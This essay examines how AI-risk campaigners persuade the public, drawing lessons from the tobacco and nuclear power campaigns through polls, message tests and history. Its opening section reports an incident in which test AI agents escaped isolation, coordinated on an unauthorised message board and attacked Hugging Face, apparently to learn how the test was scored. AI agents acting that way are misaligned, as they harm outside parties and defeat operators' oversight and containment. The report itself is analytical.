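In July 2026 campaigners gained a real event to cite instead of a prediction. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. Between 11 and 13 July, agents that were supposed to be isolated broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out.

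METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. According to METR, the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the test's scoring worked, rather than stealing the answers.

*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the message-testing firm Engagious, describes how people reacted to the story. In a dial test, participants turn a dial to show how they feel about a script as they listen to it. Engagious ran one round in late July and another in August, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Both rounds supported the case for specific safety rules.

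In July Engagious told participants to worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not, even though Musk had campaigned for Trump in 2024. In August Engagious replaced these warnings with a simple account of the Hugging Face attack. Both liberals and conservatives now found catastrophic risks plausible, and the story horrified many participants.

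Engagious calls the effect sizable, but the evidence is weak. Its summary doesn't give the groups' sizes or scores, and no control group heard the August script without the attack. Engagious also changed other parts of the script, acknowledging that the risks sound like science fiction and replacing a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising. Even if swapping the company chiefs for the attack caused the improvement, dropping the chiefs might have helped as much as adding the attack.

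Most participants had not heard of the attack before they joined the groups. This may be one reason national polls changed so little that summer. It could also mean that much of the story's effect on opinion was still to come.

The attack makes it more credible that an AI system could escape its operators' control, because the agents cooperated through a channel that nobody had authorised and attacked a company outside the test. A sceptic can still blame OpenAI, which had been testing the agents' ability to hack, for failing to contain them. To threaten humanity, a system would also have to be far more capable and do far more damage.

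### Whom people believe

Campaigners often cite expert opinion, but it did worse than any other argument in AI Impacts' survey. One possible reason is distrust of experts. Another, suggested in a comment on the survey, is that some respondents lowered their estimates of extinction risk to match the experts'. The argument gave 5% as an example of the probability that experts assign to extinction, while the respondents' own median was 11% and their mean 24%. Saying that experts disagree but take the danger seriously might work better, and it would be more accurate than claiming a consensus.

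Insiders who give up a salary or shares to warn about AI avoid the suspicion that they are advertising it. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the pioneers of modern AI, left Google in 2023 and warned publicly about the technology's dangers. Someone who resigns on those terms probably believes the warning, whereas a serving chief executive could gain from making the product sound powerful. But a sincere person can still be wrong, and colleagues who are less worried have no reason to resign, so they attract less attention. A fair test would give the same warning to randomly chosen groups and vary only whether the speaker was described as having left the company, still working there or running it.

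In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) did roughly the opposite by removing the speakers' names. They surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, which opposes federal limits on state AI laws. Sixty per cent of voters agreed with Pope Leo XIV's call for AI developers to cultivate moral discernment, and 44% agreed with Senator Josh Hawley's attack on AI as a threat to working people. Only 38% agreed with Altman's hopes for faster scientific progress. Respondents didn't know who was speaking, so the results suggest that a cautious message can do well without a famous name, but they cannot show that people trust a pope more than an executive. The pope's statement was also the easiest to accept, because he proposed no particular policy.

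Demonstrations depend less on trust in any individual. If researchers show an AI model deceiving its testers, other researchers can repeat the test. However, the testers choose the situation, so a sceptic can say that they led the model into it. A real incident is harder to dismiss as staged, but nobody can produce one on demand, and it may come too late for campaigners who wait for one. Incidents and demonstrations are evidence of particular abilities or failures. To conclude from them that AI could cause extinction, people must also accept a prediction about more capable systems, so they still need to trust someone's judgement.

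### Present harms or extinction

Some critics want campaigners to stop talking about extinction because they think it distracts from the harm AI already does. *Big bang, low bar* responds to a 2023 *Nature* editorial that made this complaint and called warnings of existential risk "fearmongering". Hoes and Gilardi designed their experiments to test whether such warnings do distract people from present harms.

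The experiments found no consistent sign that headlines about existential risk distract people from AI's immediate harms. In the first experiment, the headlines also increased people's ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms. In the second, the headlines lowered the expected impact of those harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, a result just short of statistical significance after correction. The third and largest experiment found no such fall. In all three, people remained more concerned about immediate harms than about existential risk.

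Extinction warnings could still distract institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that experiments on individuals do not show how the warnings affect funding, expertise and regulators' attention. If a regulator with ten staff assigns six to catastrophic risks, only four are left to work on discrimination by hiring software, however the public feels. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) argues that critics have to show that talk of extinction causes the neglect of other harms. Some blame such talk for the surge of investment in AI, for example, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation.

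Other people fear extinction but would rather talk about jobs and children, because these subjects reach a wider audience. In Trippenbach and colleagues' five-country survey, 57% worried about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. They also report that online searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the extinction statement and the first international AI safety summit, and rose only in August 2025, when the press covered suicides linked to chatbots. They acknowledge that search figures are volatile and do not measure support.

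Trippenbach and colleagues hope that rules won on these grounds would also reduce catastrophic risks. If a government responded to a teenager's suicide by requiring independent audits and tests before release, inspectors could also look for more dangerous abilities. They compare this with environmental policy, in which separate worries about air, wildlife and energy grew into a single agenda. But they accept that the process could stop at age limits for chatbots, which would calm the public and do nothing about superintelligence. The campaign could also provoke opponents who dismiss it as a moral panic.

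Battiston and colleagues' experiment gives some support to the worry about winning the wrong policy. People who read the pessimistic statement about jobs were clearly more in favour of taxing robots than those who read the optimistic one. Their support for redistribution and education also rose slightly, as it did after every statement. These are sensible responses to unemployment, but a government could adopt them all while AI companies continued developing AI as fast as before.

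Leading with jobs may also look like a bait and switch. If campaigners recruit people to protect jobs and then ask them to support a treaty against superintelligence, recruits may feel used, and opponents will say they were. Campaigners can respond by saying from the start that they care about both. The Engagious script covered both openly, moving from jobs and children to the Hugging Face attack and then to catastrophe. Its reception suggests that people will listen to both in one sitting, though Engagious did not test whether a script about catastrophe alone would have done worse.

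Warnings about jobs can be as hard to check as warnings about extinction. In March 2026, the polling firm Blue Rose Research (2026) surveyed 6,594 people about AI and tested messages for Democratic candidates. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), accuses the firm of using leading questions and a false claim about the number of jobs AI will destroy. ITIF is a think tank that favours rapid adoption of new technology, and its conclusion that the poll amounted to disinformation is also partisan. But its complaint points to a limit of all message tests, which measure whether a message persuades, not whether it is true. Campaigners who use an exaggerated forecast of unemployment because it tested well might lose credibility when the jobs remain.

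The gap between the two kinds of warning may have more to do with how concrete they are than with when the harm occurs. Toscano and Stone asked voters when AI companies should face major fines. Seventy per cent chose a chatbot persuading a depressed teenager to commit suicide, and 69% chose an AI system going rogue and shutting down a power plant. People took a loss of control about as seriously as a harm to a child when they could picture the damage. But they did not have to judge how likely the damage was, which is the hardest part of the extinction warning to get across.

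How much campaigners need to talk about extinction depends on what they are asking for. Participants in Engagious' July groups supported six measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The measures in the script included government tests for risks, compulsory reporting of incidents and a way to switch off AI in a crisis. None of them would halt development, and a worker who fears unemployment or a parent who fears chatbots can want them all. Those fears make a weaker case for banning superintelligence, because a ban would leave today's chatbots in place and would not stop companies from replacing workers with existing systems. Campaigners who want that ban have to persuade people that superintelligence could escape human control, which people who joined to protect jobs have not yet accepted.

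## The campaign against smoking

Smokers in 1950 also faced a risk they could not check for themselves. They enjoyed cigarettes every day, while the cancer that would kill some of them was decades away. The campaign against smoking eventually succeeded. According to Gallup's *U.S. Marijuana Smoking at Record High, Cigarettes at Low*, the share of American adults who smoke fell from 45% in 1954 to 11% in July 2026. But nearly all of that fall came after most Americans believed the warning about cancer.

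### A danger that smokers could not see

Doctors noticed that lung cancer was becoming more common long before they could explain why. Among British men over 45, its incidence rose sixfold between 1930 and 1945, according to *Medicine and the Public*. *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation* reports that experts first attributed the rise to better diagnosis or car exhaust. Men smoked more than women, but they also breathed more exhaust, so national trends could not show whether smoking or exhaust was the cause.

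In 1950, Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham in the United States and Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill in Britain published case-control studies. Such studies compare the past habits of people who have a disease with those of similar people who do not. Doll and Hill had not known about the American study, which came out just before theirs, according to *The Internationalisation of Tobacco Control, 1950–2010*. Two teams working separately were unlikely to have made the same mistake.

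In a case-control study, even a large effect can look small when almost everyone smokes, as 80% of British men did in 1950 (Kinlen 2005, *Sir Richard Doll, epidemiologist*). In an invented example, 95 of 100 lung cancer patients smoked, compared with 78 of 100 other people. The odds of smoking are 95 to 5, or 19, among the patients and 78 to 22, or about 3.5, among the others, so the odds ratio is about 5.4. For a rare disease, this is roughly how many times as likely smokers are to get it as non-smokers. *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer* gives a similar figure from real data, a combined odds ratio of 5.43 for the 25 case-control studies available by 1964.

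Smokers could not work out their risk of lung cancer from personal experience. In U.S. News & World Report's *The Truth About Smoking and Cancer* (1957), an expert put the chance at 1 in 275 for a non-smoker and 1 in 10 for someone who smoked at least two packs a day. The heavy smoker's risk was about 27 times as high, but someone with ten heavy-smoking friends could expect to lose only one of them to lung cancer, perhaps thirty years later. Smoking also caused heart disease, but heart disease was so common among non-smokers that those deaths were even harder to connect with cigarettes.

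### How the industry manufactured doubt

In December 1953 the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. They decided to ask for more evidence instead of attacking the findings directly (Kayser-Bril, 2026, *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*). John W. Hill, who ran a public relations firm, convinced them that funding science would serve them better than shunning it (*Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*).

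On 4 January 1954 the tobacco companies published a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers. The advertisement, the Tobacco Industry Research Committee's *A Frank Statement To Cigarette Smokers* (1954), acknowledged that the researchers were "doctors of professional standing", but claimed that the authorities disagreed about what caused lung cancer, that there was no proof that cigarettes did, and that the statistics could equally well implicate many other aspects of modern life. The companies promised to pay for research and to put a scientist of "unimpeachable integrity" in charge of it.

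Some of the companies' own scientists had fewer doubts. In 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at RJ Reynolds, reviewed 78 papers and concluded that clinical studies tended to confirm the link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. In 1958 a British American Tobacco scientist met leading researchers from inside and outside the industry in the United States and Canada, and reported that all but one believed smoking caused lung cancer. Some executives may have been sincere at first, since an industry lawyer recalled that many of them expected the claims to prove false. But in 1998 a senior scientist at RJ Reynolds still testified that science had not established that smoking by itself caused disease.

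Researchers call this manufactured doubt, which *The science of spin* defines as deliberately misrepresenting knowable facts and evidence to promote an agenda. It can work without convincing anyone that a product is safe. If the danger still seems uncertain, smokers have a reason to put off quitting and politicians have a reason to put off legislating.

Many Americans did think the question was open. In June 1954, Gallup found that 90% had heard that smoking might cause lung cancer, but only 39% believed it, while 29% did not and 32% had no opinion. The poll does not show that the advertisement worked. Gallup first asked about belief in mid-January, a few days after the advertisement appeared, so there is no earlier figure for comparison.

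### The Surgeon General's report

In the early 1960s the Surgeon General, the US government's leading spokesman on public health, set up a committee to judge the evidence on smoking. According to the National Library of Medicine's *The 1964 Report on Smoking and Health*, the committee reviewed more than 7,000 scientific articles and found that smokers had a 70% higher death rate than non-smokers. In the seven studies that followed people over time, smokers died of lung cancer 10.8 times as often as non-smokers. The Surgeon General released the report on Saturday, 11 January 1964, to limit the effect on the stock market and get the most coverage in the Sunday papers.

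Time commented that almost everybody had expected the conclusion and that its source mattered more than its words. The committee was impartial, unanimous and backed by the full authority of the government. Ordinary people who had no way to weigh up 7,000 articles could still decide whether to trust the committee.

Belief that smoking was a cause of lung cancer rose from 53% in July 1963 to 62% in March 1964, according to Duch, Tedin and Williams (2018) in *North American Public Opinion on Health and Smoking*. But when the polling firm Harris offered the answer that science had not yet been able to tell how smoking and lung cancer were related, 39% chose it in January 1965, almost as many as the 40% who called smoking a major cause, and 27% still chose it in 1969. That answer was close to what the industry had been telling the public, although some people with no opinion may also have found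 it convenient.

### Belief, behaviour and law

For decades, Gallup asked people what they believed about smoking and whether they smoked. The table shows Gallup's figures alongside some of the restrictions listed in Blizzard's *U.S. Smoking Habits Have Come a Long Way, Baby*.

| Year | Believed smoking was a cause of lung cancer | Had smoked in the past week | Examples of new restrictions since the previous row |
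|---|---|---|---|
| 1954 | 41% | 45% | – |
| 1957 | 50% | 42% | – |
| 1969 | 70% | 40% | Warning labels on packets (law of 1965) |
| 1972 | 70% | 43% | No advertising on radio or television (1971) |
| 1977 | 81% | 38% | Non-smoking sections on airlines and limits in public places in Arizona (1973) |
| 1981 | 83% | 35% | – |
| 1990 | 94% | 27% | No smoking on short domestic flights (1988) |
| 1999 | 92% | 23% | Settlement with 46 states (1998) |

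Between 1954 and 1972, the share of people who believed the warning about smoking rose by 29 points, but the share who smoked fell by only 2. People could evidently accept the warning for years without acting on it. After 1990, when almost everyone already believed it, smoking fell from 27% to 11%.

Addiction explained part of the gap between belief and behaviour. In 1999, 76% of smokers told Gallup they would like to give up, 72% considered themselves addicted and only 13% would take up smoking if they had their lives again. The belief may also have been weak. Someone could call smoking "one of the causes" of lung cancer and still think the danger was small or applied to other people. In 1949, before the case-control studies appeared, 60% of Americans already said smoking was harmful, while 44% smoked.

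Smokers who believed the warning could reduce their own risk by quitting, but people can't protect themselves from superintelligence by giving up chatbots. The more relevant comparison for AI is therefore how long public belief took to lead to laws. Most Americans accepted the link between smoking and cancer by 1964, but no state restricted smoking in public places until Arizona did in 1973.

### Harm to non-smokers

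When the only known victims were smokers, the industry could argue that adults should be free to choose. Evidence that smoking harmed other people weakened this argument. The Surgeon General first identified secondhand smoke as a health hazard in 1972. In 1981 the Japanese epidemiologist Takeshi Hirayama reported that non-smoking women married to heavy smokers died of lung cancer more often than those married to non-smokers. The Surgeon General's 1986 report, as quoted by Duch and colleagues, concluded that "involuntary smoking is a cause of disease, including lung cancer, in healthy nonsmokers".

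Faunalytics' *Learning From The Anti-Smoking Movement To Help Animals*, a summary of a case study for animal campaigners, credits this research with recasting smoking as a threat to others, which justified regulation. That fits Starr's finding that people tolerate much less danger when they have not chosen it.

The research seems to have been only part of the reason, since Arizona's restrictions and the airlines' non-smoking sections came eight years before Hirayama's study. In surveys by the polling firm Roper, the share of Americans who thought smoking endangered non-smokers had already risen from 46% in 1974 to 58% in 1980, and it reached 68% in 1984. Smoke also stings the eyes and clings to clothes, so people had reason to object to it before anyone linked it to cancer, a risk they could not check for themselves.

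Most Americans were slow to support strict smoking rules. By 1987 about 8 in 10 thought that other people's smoke was harmful, but only 17% wanted a total ban on smoking in restaurants, while 74% preferred separate areas. By 1999 support for a total ban had risen to 40% for restaurants and 34% for workplaces. In 2003 only 31% wanted to ban smoking in all public places, according to Riffkin's *Americans Favor Ban on Smoking in Public, but Not Total Ban*. Gallup first found a majority for such a ban in 2011, when 27 states had already passed comprehensive smoke-free laws. Most of those laws covered less than "all public places", so they may have had majority support when they passed. Still, the campaign won many restrictions without majorities as large as those that now favor caution on AI.

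The campaign against smoking makes it seem less likely that AI campaigners mainly need to persuade more people. Opponents of smoking could win locally. A city council could ban smoking in the city's restaurants, and non-smokers would notice the difference the next day.

### Taxes and lawsuits

In 1988 Californians voted for Proposition 99, which raised the state's cigarette tax by 25 cents a pack and spent part of the money on anti-smoking education. Minnesota had set aside some of its cigarette tax for prevention three years earlier, according to Blizzard. A tax discourages smoking even among people who don't believe the warnings, and spending part of it on education gives the campaign a steady income.

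Lawsuits were harder to win, because most people held smokers responsible. As late as 1999, 55% of Americans told Gallup that smokers were mostly or completely to blame for their health problems, while 30% blamed the companies. States got around this by suing over the costs to taxpayers, who were also third parties because they had not chosen to smoke. In 1994 Mississippi sued the industry to recover what it had spent treating smoking-related illness through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes.

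The same year, someone leaked a few thousand secret industry documents to a tobacco researcher, according to *The Policy Dystopia Model* (Smith and McDaniel, 2016). Almost everyone already knew that smoking was dangerous, but proof that the companies had knowingly deceived the public was an important part of the legal strategy, as Slow Boring's *The forgotten politics of “big tobacco”* explains. Campaigners also wanted to restrict cigarette marketing, which was difficult to do by law because of the constitutional right to free speech. In the 1998 settlement with 46 states, the largest companies accepted limits on their marketing, agreed to pay $206 billion and released millions more documents.

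Third Bit's *Taming Tobacco* (2026), a blog post about what the case means for technology companies, credits the combination of litigation, regulation and public pressure. It concludes that such a campaign takes decades and that "even then you get a settlement rather than a solution". The settlement came 48 years after the case-control studies, and the companies went on selling cigarettes.

### Restrictions instead of a ban

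Health groups mostly avoided asking for a ban. McDaniel and Malone (2020), in *Tobacco industry and public health responses to state and local efforts*, found 22 proposals to end tobacco sales in American states, counties and towns between 1969 and 2020. Until 2019, public health organisations typically opposed them, saying they were not based on evidence. They had also been wary of anything that opponents could call prohibition.

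A proposed ban on tobacco sales could provoke fierce resistance even where it would have affected few businesses. In 2014 the health board of Westminster, Massachusetts, proposed a ban that would have applied to eight shops. Hundreds of residents came to the hearing. The board closed it after 23 minutes because of the crowd's behaviour, and police escorted the members out. Residents then tried to remove two members from office, and the board dropped the plan. In 2019 Beverly Hills, California, became the first American city this century to vote to end most tobacco sales, this time with support from health groups.

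In polls, support for a ban depends on the wording. Between 11% and 25% of Americans have told Gallup that smoking should be "totally illegal", with the highest figure in 2018. But *Support for Policies to Prohibit the Sale of Menthol Cigarettes* (Al-Shawaf, Grooms and colleagues, 2023) reports that 57% of 6,455 adults surveyed in 2021 supported prohibiting the sale of all tobacco products. The question was about sales, so people could support the ban without wanting to punish smokers. It also had no neutral answer, and almost half of the supporters backed the ban only "somewhat". A quarter of cigarette smokers supported it, compared with 61% of other adults.

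The closest AI equivalent to a ban on cigarettes would be a ban on chatbots. Campaigners for a ban on superintelligence have an advantage over those who wanted to ban cigarettes because nobody uses superintelligence yet, but they also have no existing product whose victims they can count.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

In *Smokescreen*, Hiscott (2025) compares AI companies with the tobacco industry because the AI companies do much of the safety research on their own products and have become less open about the results. She argues that demanding clear proof of harm before regulating would repeat an old mistake. She quotes S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who called a demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay".

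The tobacco case is a good reason to distrust companies that hide or distort their findings, but people can also doubt a warning or ask for evidence in good faith. By 1964, dozens of studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and the industry was disputing something that researchers could measure. No comparable studies exist on whether AI could cause human extinction, and AI experts with no product to defend disagree about how likely that is.

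Hiscott also acknowledges that some AI leaders, unlike tobacco executives, stress the dangers of their technology. Kayser-Bril, who heads journalism at AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that reports on automated decision-making, sees this as a new strategy. In his view, tobacco companies asked for more research into present harm, while AI companies draw attention away from it by talking about future catastrophe. He notes that Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium in 2023 but none observed it.

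Kayser-Bril's evidence for this motive is thin. Historians can read the tobacco companies' internal documents, but he cites nothing similar from AI companies. Musk may have been sincere when he signed the request, and then refused to stop alone. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, warnings of extinction did little to distract people from present harms, although Kayser-Bril is more concerned about politicians being distracted. Technology companies also still use the older strategy. In a recent trial he cites, experts for Meta and YouTube argued that the evidence against the companies' products was too weak.

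The smoking case suggests that campaigns gain strength when a danger harms people who did not choose it. Warnings about superintelligence describe a danger to everyone, including people who did not choose it, but nobody has suffered from it yet. Higher electricity bills near data centers are more like secondhand smoke, because residents notice them and local officials can act. The attack on Hugging Face also harmed an outsider, but the public could see few of its effects.

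The benefits of tobacco were narrow. In the Frank Statement, tobacco companies could only claim that it gave people "solace, relaxation, and enjoyment". AI companies can promise new medicines and economic growth, and governments want AI for military reasons. Like the tobacco companies, AI companies are rich enough to spend heavily on elections, but they have more allies who want the product to succeed.

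Local victories would also matter less for AI than they did for smoking. A town's ban on smoking in restaurants protects its diners whatever the next town does, but residents of a state that bans the training of more powerful AI could still be harmed by a system trained elsewhere.

The most serious difference is that a campaign against AI may have less time. Many people died because cigarettes were regulated late, but later generations could still act. The tobacco settlement came 48 years after the first major studies, and a campaign against AI that began in 2023 and took as long would finish in 2071. Anyone who expects superintelligence within a few years would consider that far too late. The tobacco case is more encouraging for those who expect AI to develop more slowly and to cause visible accidents first.

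### What one success cannot prove

The history does not show which tactic worked. Blizzard argues that limits on advertising and on smoking in public may have achieved more than education did, because smoking began its long decline soon after cigarette advertisements left radio and television. But non-smoking sections appeared in the same years, and the share of people who believed smoking caused cancer rose by 11 points between 1972 and 1977. Taxes, lawsuits and clean-air rules later overlapped, and each may have made the others easier to win.

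Mercy For Animals' *Fight over smoking case study* (2022) argues more generally that the more reasons campaigners give for objecting to a practice, the more institutions become involved, and eventually the campaigners matter less. Airlines, city councils, health departments and courts did all act against smoking, often for different reasons. This supports AI campaigners who want to talk about jobs and children as well as extinction. But Mercy For Animals was drawing lessons from a campaign that had won, and other campaigns may have given just as many reasons and failed.

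Early efforts to ban cigarettes failed. In the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, 16 American states banned their sale because of worries about young smokers, disease and moral decline, according to McDaniel and Malone. By 1927 all of those laws were gone, after pressure from the industry, the public and the press. The campaign against smoking would have looked like a lost cause that year.

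## The campaign against nuclear power

Nuclear power resembles AI more than smoking does in that its opponents warned about harms that hardly any American had experienced, namely meltdowns and leaking waste. A nuclear plant might run for decades without hurting anyone, whereas researchers could count the people smoking had killed. But the benefit of nuclear power was easier to overlook than AI's, because electricity from uranium works the same as electricity from coal.

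Seven American states voted on restricting nuclear power in 1976, and its opponents lost in all seven. Their campaign can still look successful because orders for new reactors fell sharply. *Nuclear Power on Trial* (Post, 1979), a paper for a State Department seminar, reports that American utilities ordered 41 reactors in 1973 but only 2 in 1978. They then ordered no more for decades.

### Seven defeats in 1976

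California voted first, in June. Proposition 15 set two conditions for nuclear power, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Fallout from the California Nuclear Initiative* (1976). The federal government would have to lift its $560 million limit on liability for a nuclear accident, and the state legislature would have to find, by a two-thirds vote, that safety systems worked and that waste could be stored without escaping. If these conditions were not met, construction of new plants would stop by 1979 and existing plants would close in stages by 1987.

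Supporters described the measure as a safety rule, while opponents called it a ban in disguise. The opponents had a point, because Congress had renewed the liability limit by a large majority six months earlier and was unlikely to repeal it for California.

Supporters argued that when experts disagree so sharply, the public should decide how much risk to bear. They also asked why an industry so sure of its safety needed a limit on what it would pay after an accident. Opponents replied that the subject was too technical for voters, that nuclear plants had caused no deaths, and that building more would create jobs. According to the official ballot summary, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *California Proposition 15*, electricity might cost more.

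The six other states voted in November. The results below come from Ballotpedia's *1976 ballot measures* and its pages on Oregon's Measure 9, Washington's Initiative 325 and Montana's I-71.

| State | For restrictions | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Oregon | 42.0% | 58.0% |
| Montana | 40.7% | 59.3% |
| Washington | 33.4% | 66.6% |
| California | 32.5% | 67.5% |
| Ohio | 31.8% | 68.2% |
| Arizona | 29.9% | 70.1% |
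| Colorado | 29.3% | 70.7% |

A third of the roughly 14 million people who voted on these measures supported them. Montana's measure would have required only legislative approval for any new nuclear facility, and it still lost by almost 19 points.

In California, utilities and manufacturers had $7 million to spend against the measure, while its supporters had $1 million, according to Environmental Law Reporter. The opposing committee called itself Citizens for Jobs and Energy, according to *Nuclear Power*, an article from shortly before the vote. Ralph Nader, the consumer advocate, complained in *A Down-Home Review of Power* that General Motors, Westinghouse and other large companies were paying to defeat the measure. The federal agency for energy research also increased its publicity before the vote. Congress's auditors, the GAO, found in *Federal Attempts to Influence the Outcome of the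 June 1976 California Nuclear Referendum* (1978) that senior officials had intended to show nuclear power in a favourable light and avoid discussing its drawbacks, but had broken no law.

The spending may not have decided the result. RAND's *Evaluating nuclear power* reports that two-thirds of Californians supported continued nuclear development through 1978 and voted accordingly. In another report from the same research, Hensler and Hensler (1979) found that most people they surveyed knew very little about nuclear plants, but that how much they knew was almost unrelated to whether they liked them. People's opinions were most closely related to whether they believed radioactive waste would harm future generations, which no voter could check.

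Pacific Gas and Electric, a utility with a stake in the outcome, concluded in *California's Proposition 15* that voters thought the measure too drastic, after a campaign that stressed higher costs, lost jobs and worse alternatives. That fits the AI Policy Institute's finding, half a century later, that voters prefer safety standards for AI to a ban.

A week before the vote on Proposition 15, California's legislature passed three milder laws, one of which banned new nuclear plants until the federal government had identified a way to dispose of their waste. Environmental Law Reporter suggested that this might have persuaded undecided voters that the proposition was premature. But the federal government has never opened a permanent site for that waste, and no company has started building a nuclear plant in California since. The campaign lost the vote by two to one but still got much of what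 it wanted, probably because the threat of the ballot measure had made legislators act.

Voters were also more willing to protect their electricity bills than to restrict reactors. In the same November, Missouri voted 63% to 37% to stop utilities charging customers for power plants that were not yet operating. The measure applied to all plants, but it hurt nuclear projects most because they took so long to build. This is weak evidence because it comes from one state, and Missouri did not vote on a safety measure that year, so nobody knows whether its voters would have rejected one.

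Later votes were mixed. Ballotpedia's *Nuclear energy ballot measures* lists a measure passed in Montana in 1978 that gave voters the power to approve or reject nuclear facilities, just two years after the state had refused to give its legislature that power. Oregon and Massachusetts passed restrictions in the early 1980s. But campaigners usually lost when they asked voters to close plants that were already running, as in Maine in 1980, in Massachusetts in 1988 and repeatedly in Oregon.

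### Seabrook, Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

Some opponents abandoned ballot measures and protested at construction sites. In spring 1977, about 2,000 members of the Clamshell Alliance, a New England protest group, occupied the site of a planned plant at Seabrook, New Hampshire. Police arrested more than 1,400 of them and held many in armouries for up to two weeks. The protest drew national attention and inspired similar groups elsewhere, but one of Seabrook's two planned reactors still began commercial operation in 1990.

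Support for nuclear power was already falling by then. Resources for the Future's *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island* reports that supporters outnumbered opponents by three to one in Harris polling in the mid-1970s, and by two to one by October 1978. The protests may have contributed to this decline, but they may also have put people off. Post thought mainstream Americans disliked the long hair and odd lifestyles they associated with the protesters.

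On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Before the accident, Americans who wanted more nuclear plants outnumbered those who did not by 26 percentage points. Shortly afterwards, their lead was 1 point. It recovered to 19 points by August, disappeared twice in the autumn around the time an official inquiry was published, and stood at 12 points in January 1980, about half its level before the accident.

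Resources for the Future suggests that each side interpreted the accident to fit what it already believed. Nobody had died, so supporters could say the emergency systems had worked, while opponents could say that only luck had prevented a catastrophe. HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen* reports that when another pollster asked people directly, 42% said the accident had made them less inclined to support nuclear power, and the same share said it had made no difference. Sympathy for the antinuclear movement grew by only about 4 points between 1978 and the summer of 1979.

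The same polls cast doubt on how much majority support for an AI pause means. After Three Mile Island, between 67% and 75% of Americans approved of a temporary moratorium on new plants until safety questions had been answered. Yet in Harris's polls, supporters of new plants usually outnumbered opponents, and only 15% to 20% of Americans wanted to close every plant permanently. Pollsters could change the level of opposition by 40 points by varying how much assurance of safety the question offered. Verasight's question about pausing AI included a similar condition, so many of the people who said yes may want AI development to continue once they have been reassured about its safety.

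Chernobyl did more lasting damage. In April 1986, a reactor at the plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded and spread radiation across Europe. Soviet officials said they had evacuated 135,000 people (Los Angeles Times, 1987). American support for building more nuclear plants fell from 61% in the mid-1970s to 19% in May 1986 (Langer Research, 2011).

The sociologist Eugene Rosa, who reviewed three decades of polls with Riley Dunlap in 1994, argues in *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power* that Three Mile Island made a supportive public ambivalent and Chernobyl then made it hostile. In March 1999, almost 13 years after Chernobyl, 60% of Americans still opposed building more plants and 26% were in favour.

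But other wordings give a different history. *Public Opinion on Energy Policy, 1974-2006* (Bolsen and Cook, 2007) follows a question that mentioned that the plants would generate electricity. Support was 34% just after Chernobyl, but by 1999 a majority was in favour. People asked about "more nuclear power plants" may think of the danger, while those reminded of the electricity may think of what they would lose without the plants. The hostility after Chernobyl was real, but it was weaker when a question gave people a reason to want the plants.

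### Votes in Europe

Austria voted in November 1978 on whether to switch on a finished nuclear plant at Zwentendorf, and 50.5% said no. No major accident had yet happened. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky had hinted that he would resign if he lost, so some conservatives probably voted against him rather than the reactor. He stayed in office, parliament banned nuclear power, and the plant never opened.

Sweden held a referendum on nuclear power in March 1980, a year after Three Mile Island. All three options on the ballot accepted an eventual end to nuclear power. The strictest, which would have closed the reactors within ten years, got 38.7% of the vote. The other two, which let utilities finish and use twelve reactors first, got 58% between them. Parliament then set 2010 as the deadline for the phase-out. In 1987 the Worldwatch Institute, an environmental research group quoted by the Los Angeles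 Times, counted Sweden among the countries that had abandoned nuclear power. Sweden missed the 2010 deadline and still runs six reactors.

In November 1987, a year and a half after Chernobyl, Italians voted on whether to repeal three laws, including one that paid towns to accept nuclear plants, rather than on nuclear power itself. Between 72% and 81% voted for repeal, and Italy closed its last reactors by 1990. When a later government tried to revive nuclear power, 94% of voters rejected the plan in June 2011, three months after the Fukushima accident.

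Germany never held a national vote on nuclear power. Local farmers and students occupied a proposed reactor site at Wyhl in 1975, and the movement that followed helped to create the Green Party, which joined the national government in 1998 and negotiated a nuclear phase-out. Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in 2010, then reversed that decision within months after the Fukushima accident and set a final date for closing them. The last three plants closed in April 2023. By then Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made energy expensive, and 59% of Germans called the closure a mistake in a poll for the broadcaster ARD.

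These outcomes depended on more than the size of the majority. Austria's campaigners needed to win only once, because a plant that has never run has no workers or customers to defend it. Sweden's campaigners had to defend a planned phase-out for 30 years, and they failed. In Germany, a party that supported the campaign entered government and wrote the exit into law, and the law was still in force when public opinion turned against it. A promise to stop AI development at some future date would be most like Sweden's phase-out, since each new government could postpone it.

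### For nuclear power, but not nearby

People who supported nuclear power often did not want a plant near them. In October 1978, when supporters of new plants still outnumbered opponents by two to one nationally, Harris found that 56% of Americans opposed having one in their community and 35% were in favour. The results were almost the same just after the Three Mile Island accident, so the accident cannot explain the local opposition, as Rosa also points out. Gallup recorded a sharp rise in such opposition between 1976 and 1986.

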